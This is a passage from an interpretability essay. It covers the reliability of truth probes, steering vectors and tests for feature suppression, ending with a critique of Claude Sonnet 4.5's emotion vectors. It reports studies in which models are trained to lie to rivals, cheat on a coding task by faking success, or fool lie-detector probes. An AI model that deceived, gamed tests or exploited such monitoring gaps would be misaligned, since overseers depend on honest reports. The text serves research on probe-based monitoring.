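Which of the two directions dominates depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12 they explained about 0.33 each, and by the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P.

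Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, their AUROC on the negated versions was near 0. In the middle layers, they worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

These figures fit the formula above. Equal shares of variance at layer 12 suggest that t_G and t_P are about equally long there. If so, a difference of means computed from affirmative statements should barely separate true negated statements from false ones. Bürger and colleagues found no such separation at layer 12 of a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. Perhaps the early layers have already matched Paris with France, but the circuits that process negation have not yet finished.

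A true negated sentence can therefore score negative at layer 7 and positive a few layers later, even if no component suppresses its truth. The wording of the prompt can also change the probe's direction. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes, the directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the old ones in the early and middle layers.

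### True, false and neither

In the two-direction model, a true statement and a false one of the same polarity lie at exactly opposite ends of a line through μ. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) question this arrangement in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no grounds to represent as either true or false. For each of 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, they trained one probe to separate true statements from all others, one for false statements and one for statements that are neither.

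The average cosine similarities between the probe directions for "true" and "false" were all above −1, the value for exact opposites. The researchers also computed the effective rank of each pair of directions, which is 1 for exact opposites and 2 for directions of equal length at right angles. It averaged 1.73 for a standard classifier and 1.93 for their own method, which learns which tokens carry the signal and generalised better to new topics.

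This result depends on where the invented statements lie, because they are among the negative examples for both probes. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 1.73), which form an equilateral triangle. The mean of the true statements minus the mean of the rest is (1.5, −0.87). For false statements, the same difference is (−1.5, −0.87). The cosine similarity between these two directions is −0.5, as it is for any three evenly spaced concepts. Two unit vectors at this angle have an effective rank of 1.93 by the usual definition. An average over many models could match this value by coincidence, however. If the invented statements averaged (0, 0) instead, the two directions would be exact opposites.

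The main finding is that statements without a truth value are represented off the line between true and false. Probes trained only on true and false statements can't represent this. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that such probes often labelled invented statements true or false with high confidence. A negative truth score for a statement about the invented city of Staakess therefore doesn't show that the model represents the statement as false.

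### Earlier sentences

A truth probe's score for a sentence also depends on the text before it, and in many cases it should. "In New York, days are shortest in December" is more plausible after a sentence confirming that December is a winter month in New York. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama2-7b with school science questions. One of its logistic probes, trained on sentences without premises, gave statements an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.75 after supporting premises and 0.25 after contradicting ones.

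However, irrelevant premises had nearly as large an effect. Unrelated sentences shifted this probe's probabilities 0.85 times as much as relevant premises did, and strings of random letters shifted them 0.89 times as much. When the researchers trained the probe on statements that followed premises, the effects of irrelevant text fell to roughly half the effect of relevant premises. Some of the shift in a truth score after a long text may therefore be unrelated to the text's content.

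Schouten and colleagues distinguish a model's prior belief in a statement, which ignores the context, from a conditional belief, which takes the context to be true. They found no layer where a probe was accurate and ignored the context, so the models don't seem to store prior beliefs separately. This makes it harder to say what a truth score measures in the middle of a conversation.

### The conversation study

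In January 2026, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a truth direction can reverse over a single conversation. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

A language model wrote yes/no questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct. Because "yes" and "no" were equally often the factual answer, a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising one of the words. Some questions were generic and asked about basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") or the model's identity. Others were specific to a conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

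The researchers gave the model each question with both answers in turn, and recorded the activation as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". This allowed them to score answers that the model would not have chosen. They trained a logistic probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to the generic questions, then applied it at different points in a conversation and summarised the results as

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

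Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when they score lower. The subtraction cancels the probe's offset, so the margin doesn't depend on the score's zero point.

The first test used a short prompt where the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The prompt then gives two sample questions with opposite answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the sun. The probe separated factual from non-factual answers cleanly before this prompt, less well after the announcement, and in reverse after the samples. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way, and both reversals appeared in another model, Qwen3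 14B.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. So they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labelled by the facts. This should remove from the probe whatever reverses on opposite day, much as training on negated statements removes t_P. They used the new probe for the rest of the study.

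### Consciousness and chakras

The main experiments gave Gemma two conversations it had not taken part in, formatted as if it had written the replies. One was a published conversation about whether a model is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, in some Indian traditions) and ends up calling itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues included this more extreme case because the answers to its questions should be less open to dispute than answers to questions about consciousness.

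The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. The margins for questions about consciousness and chakras fell below zero, so the non-factual answers scored higher overall. The model's own accuracy followed a similar pattern.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
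| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The reversals appeared in nearly every layer where the probe worked at all. They were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds its direction without truth labels, also tended to do worse than chance on the conversation-specific questions. After long conversations it often misclassified even general facts.

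Several variations help to narrow down the cause.

- The researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. The margin reversed in much the same way.
- In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn.
- They added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says that the model is under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The chakras margin recovered substantially but did not become positive. The generic margin unexpectedly shrank, although the model still answered 94.8 percent of the generic questions correctly.
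- After a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a language model called Gemma becoming conscious had a larger effect, but still much less than the conversations.

Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model with a separate direction, which they fitted to activations just before the model's answer to predict whether it should be "Yes". In an empty context, this made the model say "yes" more often to both sets of questions. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made it say "no" more often. After the consciousness conversation, it made the model say "yes" more often again. So the effect of a steering direction can reverse, and testing it in one long conversation won't show whether it will reverse in another. Because this direction came from a different token, the experiment does not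 test whether the factuality direction itself affects the model's answers.

### What a summed margin can hide

Very different changes can produce the same margin. Here are invented scores for the two answers to one question, before a conversation and after four possible changes.

| | Factual answer | Non-factual answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | +3 | −3 | +6 |
| Both scores fall | −1 | −7 | +6 |
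| The scores trade places | −3 | +3 | −6 |
| Only the non-factual score rises | +3 | +9 | −6 |
| Only the factual score falls | −9 | −3 | −6 |

If both scores fall by the same amount to below zero, the margin doesn't change, but a monitor that treats negative scores as non-factual would reject both answers. The last three rows have the same negative margin, even though both answers count as factual in one row and neither does in another. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also plotted the two kinds of answer separately. In the consciousness conversation, all answers moved somewhat towards the non-factual end, and the order of the two kinds clearly reversed.

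Summing the margins across questions also hides how the probe did on each one. If nine questions have a margin of +1 and one has a margin of −12, the total is −3, even though the probe ranks the answers correctly for nine questions out of ten. If half the questions reverse completely, the total can be zero, as it would be for a probe that detects nothing. After the consciousness conversation, Gemma still answered 36.4 percent of the questions about consciousness correctly. We can't determine from the summed margin whether the probe's scores also reversed on the questions Gemma answered correctly.

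The total margin can also hide a shift toward "yes" or "no" when the question set contains equal numbers of each answer. If a conversation adds 2 to the score of every "Yes", the margin rises by 2 for each question whose factual answer is "yes" and falls by 2 for each question whose answer is "no", so the total stays the same. Reporting the fraction of questions with a negative margin for each factual answer would reveal most of these cases. It would also make question sets of different sizes comparable, since a sum grows with the number of questions.

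### Belief, role or probe

A negative margin might mean that the model's beliefs changed, that it took on a different role, or that the probe had never measured factuality.

If the conversation changed what the model believes, the change should outlast the role that produced it. The model should defend its new claims when challenged and rely on them when it reasons about other things. The results fit this poorly, because the margin swung back and forth within one argument, and a single critical exchange undid much of the change in the chakras conversation. But some of that change remained, and the study did not test whether the model used the new claims in further reasoning.

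The role explanation predicts that scores will depend on the character the model is currently playing. They should reverse when the model switches sides, whether or not it wrote the earlier replies, and change less after a story, where the model is only the narrator. The results matched these predictions, and Lampinen and colleagues favour this explanation.

But playing a role doesn't always move a truth probe very far. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe to score false statements those figures would have believed, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Fine-tuning the model to answer in character raised the scores by only 0.05, and the model defended these claims 14 percent of the time when challenged. For comparison,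 they tested a model with emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly harmful. In this model, scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and it defended false claims 56 percent of the time.

The two studies' results may differ because their probes were applied to different text. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain statements and placed the test statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own yes/no answers. Moving the statements into the model's reply did not significantly change Sturgeon and colleagues' results, so who is speaking probably can't explain the difference alone. Role-play did raise the historical falsehoods' scores relative to those of other falsehoods for all 15 characters, so the role had some effect in their study too.

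The remaining possibility is that the probe measured something that usually coincides with factuality. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can happen in a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so training a probe on ally conversations can't determine which of the two it will track.

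Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. On rival conversations, a probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. The prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite bit, so the same probe must have an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, though they had about twice as many training examples and may only have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt. The ally-trained probe's score could therefore have misled someone who took it for a truth probe into concluding that the model was hiding or suppressing the truth. In two other models, which gave every rival the same answer, the ally-trained probes did not reverse. A reversal is therefore possible, but not guaranteed, when the true bit and the prescribed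 answer have the same labels in the probe's training data.

This explains the opposite-day result well. It can also explain the later reversals, even though the second probe's training data included opposite day. Including opposite day separates the factual answer from the answer the user requested, but not from what the current character would sincerely claim, because the training data contained no character with sincere false beliefs. A probe that had learned to track the character's sincere claims would classify both training conditions correctly and still reverse when the model plays a god.

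*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) offers some indirect support. A standard truth probe performed close to chance on characters who assert falsehoods. Training the probe on questions with forced opposite answers improved it, but so did reading it at the end of the turn and adding the chat format, so the training data was only part of the problem.

The role and probe explanations are compatible, and together they seem to me the most likely account. The role would determine which answer fits the conversation, and the probe would measure that fit. If so, the direction meant the same thing throughout, and the label "factuality" was wrong.

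One way to test this would be to train a probe on varied role-played conversations with factual labels, then apply it to new characters and topics. If it still ranked the factual answers higher, the activations would have contained the truth all along. If it failed, it would be more likely that the representation itself had changed, though a non-linear code could still preserve the truth. The probe should stay fixed across conditions, because refitting can itself create differences. When Jayabahu refitted a probe for each of 14 prompts to one unchanged model, its AUROC with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Controlling what the user says would also help. *Not One Belief* (2026) does this to separate the effect of a challenge from the effect of the answer the user mentions.

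## What it takes to show suppression

To show that a network suppresses a feature, a researcher has to identify a component that lowers the feature, then show that removing the component or patching its output raises the feature. A low score isn't enough to do either, and neither is a score that changes sign between two contexts, because such scores don't identify a component.

Written out, the test is

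F(with o replaced by r) − F(with o) > 0

where o is the component's output on the text in question, r is a reference output and F is the strength of the feature. The result depends on how the researcher chooses r and how she measures F.

To claim that the model suppresses anger in one particular letter, a researcher needs to compare the head's output on that letter with its average output or its output on a matched letter. If a head contributes −5 to the feature on every text, for example, replacing its output with zero raises the feature by 5, but replacing it with the head's average output changes nothing.

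Measuring F with the original probe is risky because of overlap. In the two-feature example near the start, ablating the component that wrote feature B raised the probe's score for feature A, even though A didn't change. The researcher should therefore also measure the concept's effect on the model's output, such as how likely angry words become. If later layers read A in the same way as the probe, the output will change too, and B does in effect suppress A. If the output stays the same, the overlap probably affects only the probe's score.

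The test can also miss real suppression, since backup heads sometimes compensate for part of an ablated head's effect. Any ablation disturbs a model somewhat, so a rise is stronger evidence of suppression if ablating other components of similar size doesn't produce it.

### Results to expect from three interventions

Suppose an anger probe scores a model's activations relative to neutral text. At a score of +3 the model's replies are angry, near 0 they are neutral, and at −3 they are conspicuously calm. A researcher who suspects that one attention head suppresses anger can add or subtract the anger direction after that head, or ablate the head.

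| | Absence | Opposition | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by other components | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Written by the suspected head | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| **Score before intervening** | 0 (neutral) | −3 (calm) | 0 (neutral) |
| **After adding 3** | +3 (angry) | 0 (neutral) | +3 (angry) |
| **After subtracting 3** | −3 (calm) | −6 (very calm) | −3 (calm) |
| **After ablating the head** | 0 (neutral) | 0 (neutral) | +3 (angry) |

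Adding and subtracting give identical results under absence and suppression because both interventions act on the total, which is zero in either case. Only ablating the head distinguishes absence from suppression.

Ablating the head raises the score by 3 under opposition as well, because the head was writing "calm". A researcher who looked only at the change in the score would mistake this for suppression, so she also has to check whether anger appears.

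Suppression can also push the score below zero. If the head wrote −6 in the last column, the score would start at −3, and adding or subtracting the direction would give the same results as under opposition. Ablating the head would still bring the score to +3 and make the replies angry.

Some concepts, such as references to JSON, have no opposite. For these, the opposition column doesn't apply, and subtracting the direction from a text without JSON should have no visible effect.

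### Why a direction can read well and steer badly

The table is based on the assumption that moving an activation along the probe's direction changes the concept. That assumption often fails, partly because the entries of an activation are correlated.

In the earlier example with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, the probe's weights were (2, −2) and the pattern was (1, 0.5). Suppose the next layer computes x₁ + x₂. Moving one unit along the probe's direction doesn't change this sum, because x₁ rises as much as x₂ falls. Moving one unit along the pattern raises it by 1.34. But if the next layer computes 2x₁ − 2x₂, the probe's direction has the larger effect, 2.83 compared with 0.89 for the pattern. How well a direction steers depends on what later layers compute, which the probe's accuracy doesn't measure.

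Later layers are also nonlinear. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(s − 2), where s is the probe score, and a text scores −1. Adding 2 to the score leaves the neuron's output at 0, while adding 4 raises it to 1. Subtracting any amount has no effect. A researcher who tried only adding 2 and subtracting might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the feature.

A large push can also move activations outside their normal range, so that the output changes for reasons unrelated to the concept. The safe size varies a lot between models. Sadeghi and Becker set their standard push at 10 percent of the activation's length for Llama and Qwen, but only 1 percent for Gemma, where a 10 percent push had a side effect about 100 times as large.

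### The best probe and the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment tested whether the direction that reads a concept best also steers it best. They built a family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ adjusts strongly for correlations, which gives a filter. As λ grows, w_λ approaches the plain difference of means. They express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry.

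Some directions disturb the model more than others, so to compare them fairly, the researchers measured how much pushing along each one changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. They then compared the directions at strengths that produced the same amount of change.

In all three models, and for both truth and sentiment, reading worked best with λ close to τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the difference of means. Across ten depths in each model, the best steering direction was the same as the best probe or closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 cases.

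Steering with the best probe instead of the difference of means lost more of the effect for some concepts than for others. For truth, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference of means did. Geometry explains most of this loss. Suppose only the part of a push along Δμ affects the answer. A direction with a cosine of 0.25 to Δμ, pushed 1.5 times as hard for the same side effect, should then have about 38 percent of the effect of Δμ. Predictions made this way closely followed the shape of the measured curves in all six combinations of model and concept, although they were too low for Gemma.

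For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and some intermediate directions steered 27 to 56 percent better. But the probe used long extracts from reviews, while the steering prompts were short extracts with a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The gap between the best probe and the best steering direction remained in all six combinations.

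But the difference of means isn't always the better choice. With matched texts for truth in Gemma, the direction at λ = τ steered 1.3 times as strongly as the difference of means, mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt had weakened it. The results cover only three models and only directions computed from a formula, and a trained logistic probe may differ.

Another experiment shows why steering needs a control. Sadeghi and Becker took factual questions that a model had answered wrongly but got right in at least one of five further attempts. Steering towards "unknown" corrected 11, 3 and 3 percent of these answers in the three models, while a random direction with the same side effect corrected 6, 6 and 9 percent. With only 33 to 71 questions per model, the two sets of results are hard to tell apart, so they do not show that steering released suppressed knowledge. The answers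 may have been close calls that any push could change.

### Anti-steerability

Even a good steering direction can move individual examples the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, called this anti-steerability. They computed difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions about traits such as willingness to accept new goals. They added each vector to a chat model at seven strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5, and measured the logit of the answer showing the trait minus the logit of the other answer. A question is anti-steerable if this difference falls as the strength increases. In several datasets, almost half the questions were anti-steerable.

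Part of the cause was the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the answer showing the trait was option A or option B, so the vectors shouldn't have been biased towards either letter. Some still worked much better when that answer was A, and others when it was B.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would help. They used 36 datasets of the same kind and seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and the answer. Vectors from all seven types had a positive average effect on Llama-2-7B-chat. Yet steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on 29 to 43 percent of test questions, depending on the prompt type. Across datasets, the share ranged from 3 percent to 50 percent, which is what one would expect from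 a vector with no consistent effect.

A positive average effect can hide negative effects on many questions. If steering raises the lead by 2 on 65 of 100 questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 35, the average effect is +0.95. Statistical significance doesn't rule this out either. If the effects are normally distributed and 43 percent are negative, the average is only 0.18 standard deviations above zero. In a test with 500 questions, that average would still be about four standard errors above zero, and a paper could correctly report a highly significant effect.

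The activations used to compute a vector give some warning. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, identified two geometric predictors. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences that it averages. Separability is

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((v₊ + v₋)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average projections of the two classes on the steering direction, and v₊ and v₋ are their variances. Datasets with higher values of either had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. In the six most steerable datasets, between 9.5 and 22.5 percent of questions moved the wrong way. In the six least steerable, about half did, and for some prompt types the average effect was negative.

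More training data probably wouldn't have fixed the weak vectors, because most vectors hardly changed after about 150 pairs of examples. Braun thinks they were weak because one fixed direction is too simple for behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way.

Braun also found that classifiers could separate the two classes with little overlap even in less steerable datasets. This seems to be another case where reading works well but steering doesn't, though the evidence is weak because the classifiers were scored on their own training data. Good separation is easy to get on training data with only 1,000 activations of 4,096 entries each.

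Both predictors describe whole datasets, so they don't show which questions will reverse. The experiments also used one fairly old model and multiple-choice questions, and the percentages may differ for free text. But a researcher who subtracts an anger direction from one letter and finds the reply gets angrier shouldn't conclude that the direction was suppressing anger. She should test many letters and report how many replies get angrier, how many get calmer, and the average change.

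### How models process "not"

Negation is a natural place to look for suppression, because a model could process "not Y" by lowering everything related to Y. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two hypotheses using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes animals in general and then lowers amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which promotes words like "mammal". A probe for amphibians could score low at the end of the prompt in both cases. Under construction, it might score low just because no component wrote "amphibian" there.

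The researchers first found that models often get such prompts wrong. On 648 negated prompts, six models preferred the right answer to the wrong one only 45 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 97 percent on the same prompts without the negation. But adding the negation shifted the preference in the right direction at least 95 percent of the time. So the models did process the negation, but something else often outweighed its effect.

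To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention modules by letting the current token attend only to itself and to the first token of the text. This is a fairly gentle ablation, because the last token of the prompt already gives those two tokens 64 to 80 percent of its attention. Disabling all attention modules from the best starting layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent in Mistral-7B. The starting layer was chosen using the same prompts, so the improved figures are probably a little optimistic. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to shortcut heads, which promote words associated with Y, such as "frog", whether or not the prompt contains "not".

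They then looked for the modules that process negation correctly. When they disabled attention in a few layers at a time, Llama's accuracy dropped sharply around layer 14. They also replaced the attention outputs in a few layers with those from the prompt without the negation, and counted how often a right answer became wrong. This also pointed to the middle layers. The results for Mistral were similar.

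These interventions are good evidence that the middle layers matter for negation, but they don't distinguish suppression from construction. Accuracy depends only on whether "mammal" has a higher logit than "frog", and an ablation can reverse that order in two ways. Here is an example with invented logits.

| | "mammal" | "frog" | Lead of "mammal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ablation | 5 | 3 | +2 |
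| The ablation removes construction | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| The ablation removes suppression | 5 | 6 | −1 |

The same problem affects the shortcut heads. Disabling them increases the lead of "mammal" over "frog", which would also happen if they suppressed "mammal" and had no effect on "frog".

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to distinguish between the hypotheses. This method converts an intermediate output directly into scores for every word in the vocabulary. They applied it to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 and had a language model label the ten most promoted words in each layer. For more than 80 percent of prompts, at least one layer promoted a word related to "not Y", such as "solid" for "not gas". They repeated this with the most demoted words and found words related to Y for more than 30 percent of prompts. Both counts peaked at layer 14, where the ablation had done the most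 damage. They conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction plays the larger role.

The case for construction is fairly strong. Besides the word lists, it has some support from a manual search that found sparse autoencoder latents promoting "not Y" words in later MLP layers for 8 of about 20 prompts. But comparing 80 percent with 30 percent may exaggerate the difference, because "not Y" usually covers far more words than Y. For example, almost any place in Europe, Africa or America counts as related to "not in Asia".

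The case for suppression is weaker because it rests on which words the attention outputs demote. The logit lens, like direct logit attribution, doesn't account for later layers, which can change or erase a component's output. A more direct test would be to disable the layers around layer 14 and report the logits of "frog" and "mammal" separately, each relative to unrelated words. If the relative logit of "frog" rose, those layers had been suppressing it.

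### When removing a direction changes nothing

If adding a direction produces a behaviour, the direction is sufficient for it, but the model may not normally rely on that direction. To test whether the direction is necessary, a researcher removes it and checks whether the behaviour becomes less common. To test for suppression, she removes a component and looks for a rise instead. The necessity test still matters here, because a claim that a model suppresses a feature means little if the model never uses the direction that supposedly represents it.

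In two informal experiments from 2026, directions that predicted a behaviour failed this kind of check. One examined refusal and sycophancy in several open models. Subtracting increasing multiples of a direction reduced the behaviour in every case, but projecting the direction out often did not. Subtraction can change an activation much more. If an activation's projection onto the direction is 2, subtracting 10 changes it to −8, which may be far outside its normal range, while projecting the direction out changes it only to 0.

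In Gemma-2, projecting out the difference of means for refusal made refusals 3 percentage points more common, while projecting out a logistic probe's direction made them less common. In Llama-3, projecting out the difference of means for sycophancy reduced sycophancy, while projecting out the logistic probe's direction had no effect. The proposed explanation is that some of the directions mostly tracked a correlated property, such as formality or length. In support of this, removing the main source of variation within the classes before computing the Gemma-2 difference of means turned the 3-point rise in refusals into a 17-point fall.

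In the other experiment, the experimenter gave a small model, Gemma-2-2B, a coding task it had supposedly failed seven times, along with a forbidden way to fake success. A probe on the model's replies separated cheating replies from honest ones. The experimenter then subtracted the probe's direction from every token while the model wrote new replies. Two language models judged the results in three conditions. Cheating didn't change on average according to one judge, but fell by 9 points according to the other, almost entirely because of one condition.

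These results are too noisy to rule out a moderate effect. With 30 to 50 replies per condition, the change in any one condition is uncertain by 20 to 25 points in either direction. The judges also disagreed about what counted as cheating. In one condition without subtraction, one judge found cheating in 80 percent of the replies, while the other found it in 33 percent of the same replies.

Steering with emotion vectors had changed the cheating rate considerably, and the experimenter concluded from this that adding directions works where subtracting them fails. But those vectors were computed from stories rather than taken from a probe on replies, and they were applied at an earlier layer, so either difference could explain the result. Subtraction also worked with another direction computed from stories, about whether an AI agent had permission to act, reducing cheating by 5 to 45 points in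 seven of nine tests.

Neither experiment has gone through peer review. The one on refusal and sycophancy reports that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but lists a value of 0.49 for one of them. Its rule for predicting which directions will pass the check uses a threshold chosen on the same data. Both experiments fit Sadeghi and Becker's finding that reading and steering work best with different directions, so they are a good reason to run a necessity check but not a reliable guide to how often directions fail it.

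A failed check doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, either. The same information may also lie along other directions, or later layers may rebuild what the researcher removed. She can test this by training new probes after the removal, at the same layer and at later ones. If any of them still detects the concept, the removal was incomplete, and the unchanged behaviour is weak evidence about whether the model needs the feature.

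## A worked case: the emotion probes of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal directions for emotion concepts, and that pushing the model along them changes its behaviour. They call these directions emotion vectors and also use them as probes. They have good evidence that the vectors affect behaviour, but a negative score on one is weak evidence that the model suppresses the emotion. Some of their own results suggest other explanations for negative scores.

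### Building the vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. The researchers instructed the model to convey the emotion through actions, thoughts and dialogue without naming it, which makes it less likely that a vector just detects the word.

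The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, since the first few sentences might not show the emotion. Each emotion's vector is the average over its stories minus m, the mean over all 171 emotions. They also ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the principal components that together explain half the variance in those activations, and projected these components out of every vector. Most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

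The labels fix the orientation, so the "calm" vector points towards the calm stories. The zero point is less clear. The vector starts at the average of all 171 emotions, not at text without calm, and this average includes stories about people who are calm, serene and relaxed. The paper's description of the method also doesn't mention subtracting m from the activations being scored, so the scores may include a constant offset.

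Projecting the neutral components out of an emotion vector does not make neutral text score zero. PCA normally finds the directions in which neutral activations vary around their mean and ignores the mean itself. Suppose the neutral activations are (3, t), where t varies around zero, and the "calm" vector is (1, 1). The main neutral component is (0, 1), and projecting it out of the "calm" vector leaves (1, 0). Neutral texts scored 3 + t before the projection and all score 3 afterward, so the projection removes the fluctuation but not the offset. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found that the projection removed some fluctuation between tokens, and their main findings held without the projection.

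### What a negative "calm" score supports

Because the vectors are mean-centred, their scores must sum to zero when weighted by the vectors' lengths, so some must be negative. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the activation just before the model's reply, averaged over a mix of neutral and emotionally charged prompts. The results fit the constraint closely. In the finished model, 94 of the 171 averages are negative, and the mean of all 171 is 0.0001.

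They made the same measurements on the model before post-training, the stage in which a text predictor learns to act as an assistant.

| Emotion | Before post-training | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.0136 | +0.0267 | +0.0403 |
| Calm | +0.0068 | +0.0108 | +0.0040 |
| Angry | −0.0166 | −0.0159 | +0.0007 |
| Happy | +0.0113 | −0.0063 | −0.0176 |
| Spiteful | −0.0055 | −0.0359 | −0.0304 |

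The score for anger was just as negative before post-training, so the third column alone doesn't show that post-training taught the model to suppress anger. The score for happiness did fall, which is more informative because the researchers used the same vectors on both models, assuming that the vectors kept their meaning. That the score also crossed zero adds no information. The fall doesn't establish suppression either, because the model might have stopped adding as much happiness. Part of the fall could also come from the zero-sum constraint, since the large increases for brooding, gloomy and similar emotions force other scores down.

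The reference point also changes within the study. For one analysis of blackmail, the researchers rescaled the scores using the mean and standard deviation over more than 6,000 transcripts. If the mean calm score were 0.010 and the standard deviation 0.004, a transcript scoring 0.006 would get a rescaled score of −1, even though its original score was positive.

In their coloured transcripts, Sofroniew and colleagues use red for "increased" activation and blue for "decreased". The colours show the score itself, scaled to the transcript, so blue doesn't necessarily mean that the score fell. In one example, the "loving" score is negative on most of a passage that the paper describes as businesslike. In another, the "calm" score is close to zero on a user's frantic, excited message. The most likely explanation in both cases is that the emotion is absent, although only the "loving" score is negative.

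The sign of a calm score needs extra caution because the same text could score below zero on one "calm" vector and above zero on another. The researchers built a second set of vectors from dialogues, and on 12 test prompts the two sets mostly agreed, with an average R² of 0.66 across emotions. (R² is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other predicts.) But agreement was much lower for calm and loving.

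A negative "calm" score directly supports only the claim that the activation extends less far towards the calm stories than the reference point does. The text could be furious, excited or dull. A strongly negative score may well indicate agitation, because the words that the "calm" vector makes less likely include "desperate" and a swear word. The score would then indicate the opposite of calm, but it still wouldn't show that any component had suppressed calm.

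### Feeling and not feeling an emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not. In early layers, the emotion word had a similar positive score in both versions. By the late layers, the score for the negated version had dropped to "near-zero", while the other remained strongly positive. If the vectors' negative ends represented opposite emotions, "not feeling sad" might be expected to score below zero for sadness. The paper's text doesn't give exact values, but its description fits the absence of an emotion better than its opposite, which makes sense because someone who isn't sad isn't necessarily happy.

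The two versions were already distinguishable in early layers at the end of the user's statement, but only in later layers just before the Assistant's reply.

The drop to near zero could happen even if no component suppresses the emotion. Suppose the scores are cosine similarities, as in much of the study, and the probe direction stays the same between layers. The residual stream's norm usually grows as components add to it, so a constant projection onto the probe direction gives a smaller cosine similarity in later layers.

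| | Projection, early layer | Cosine, early layer | Projection, late layer | Cosine, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
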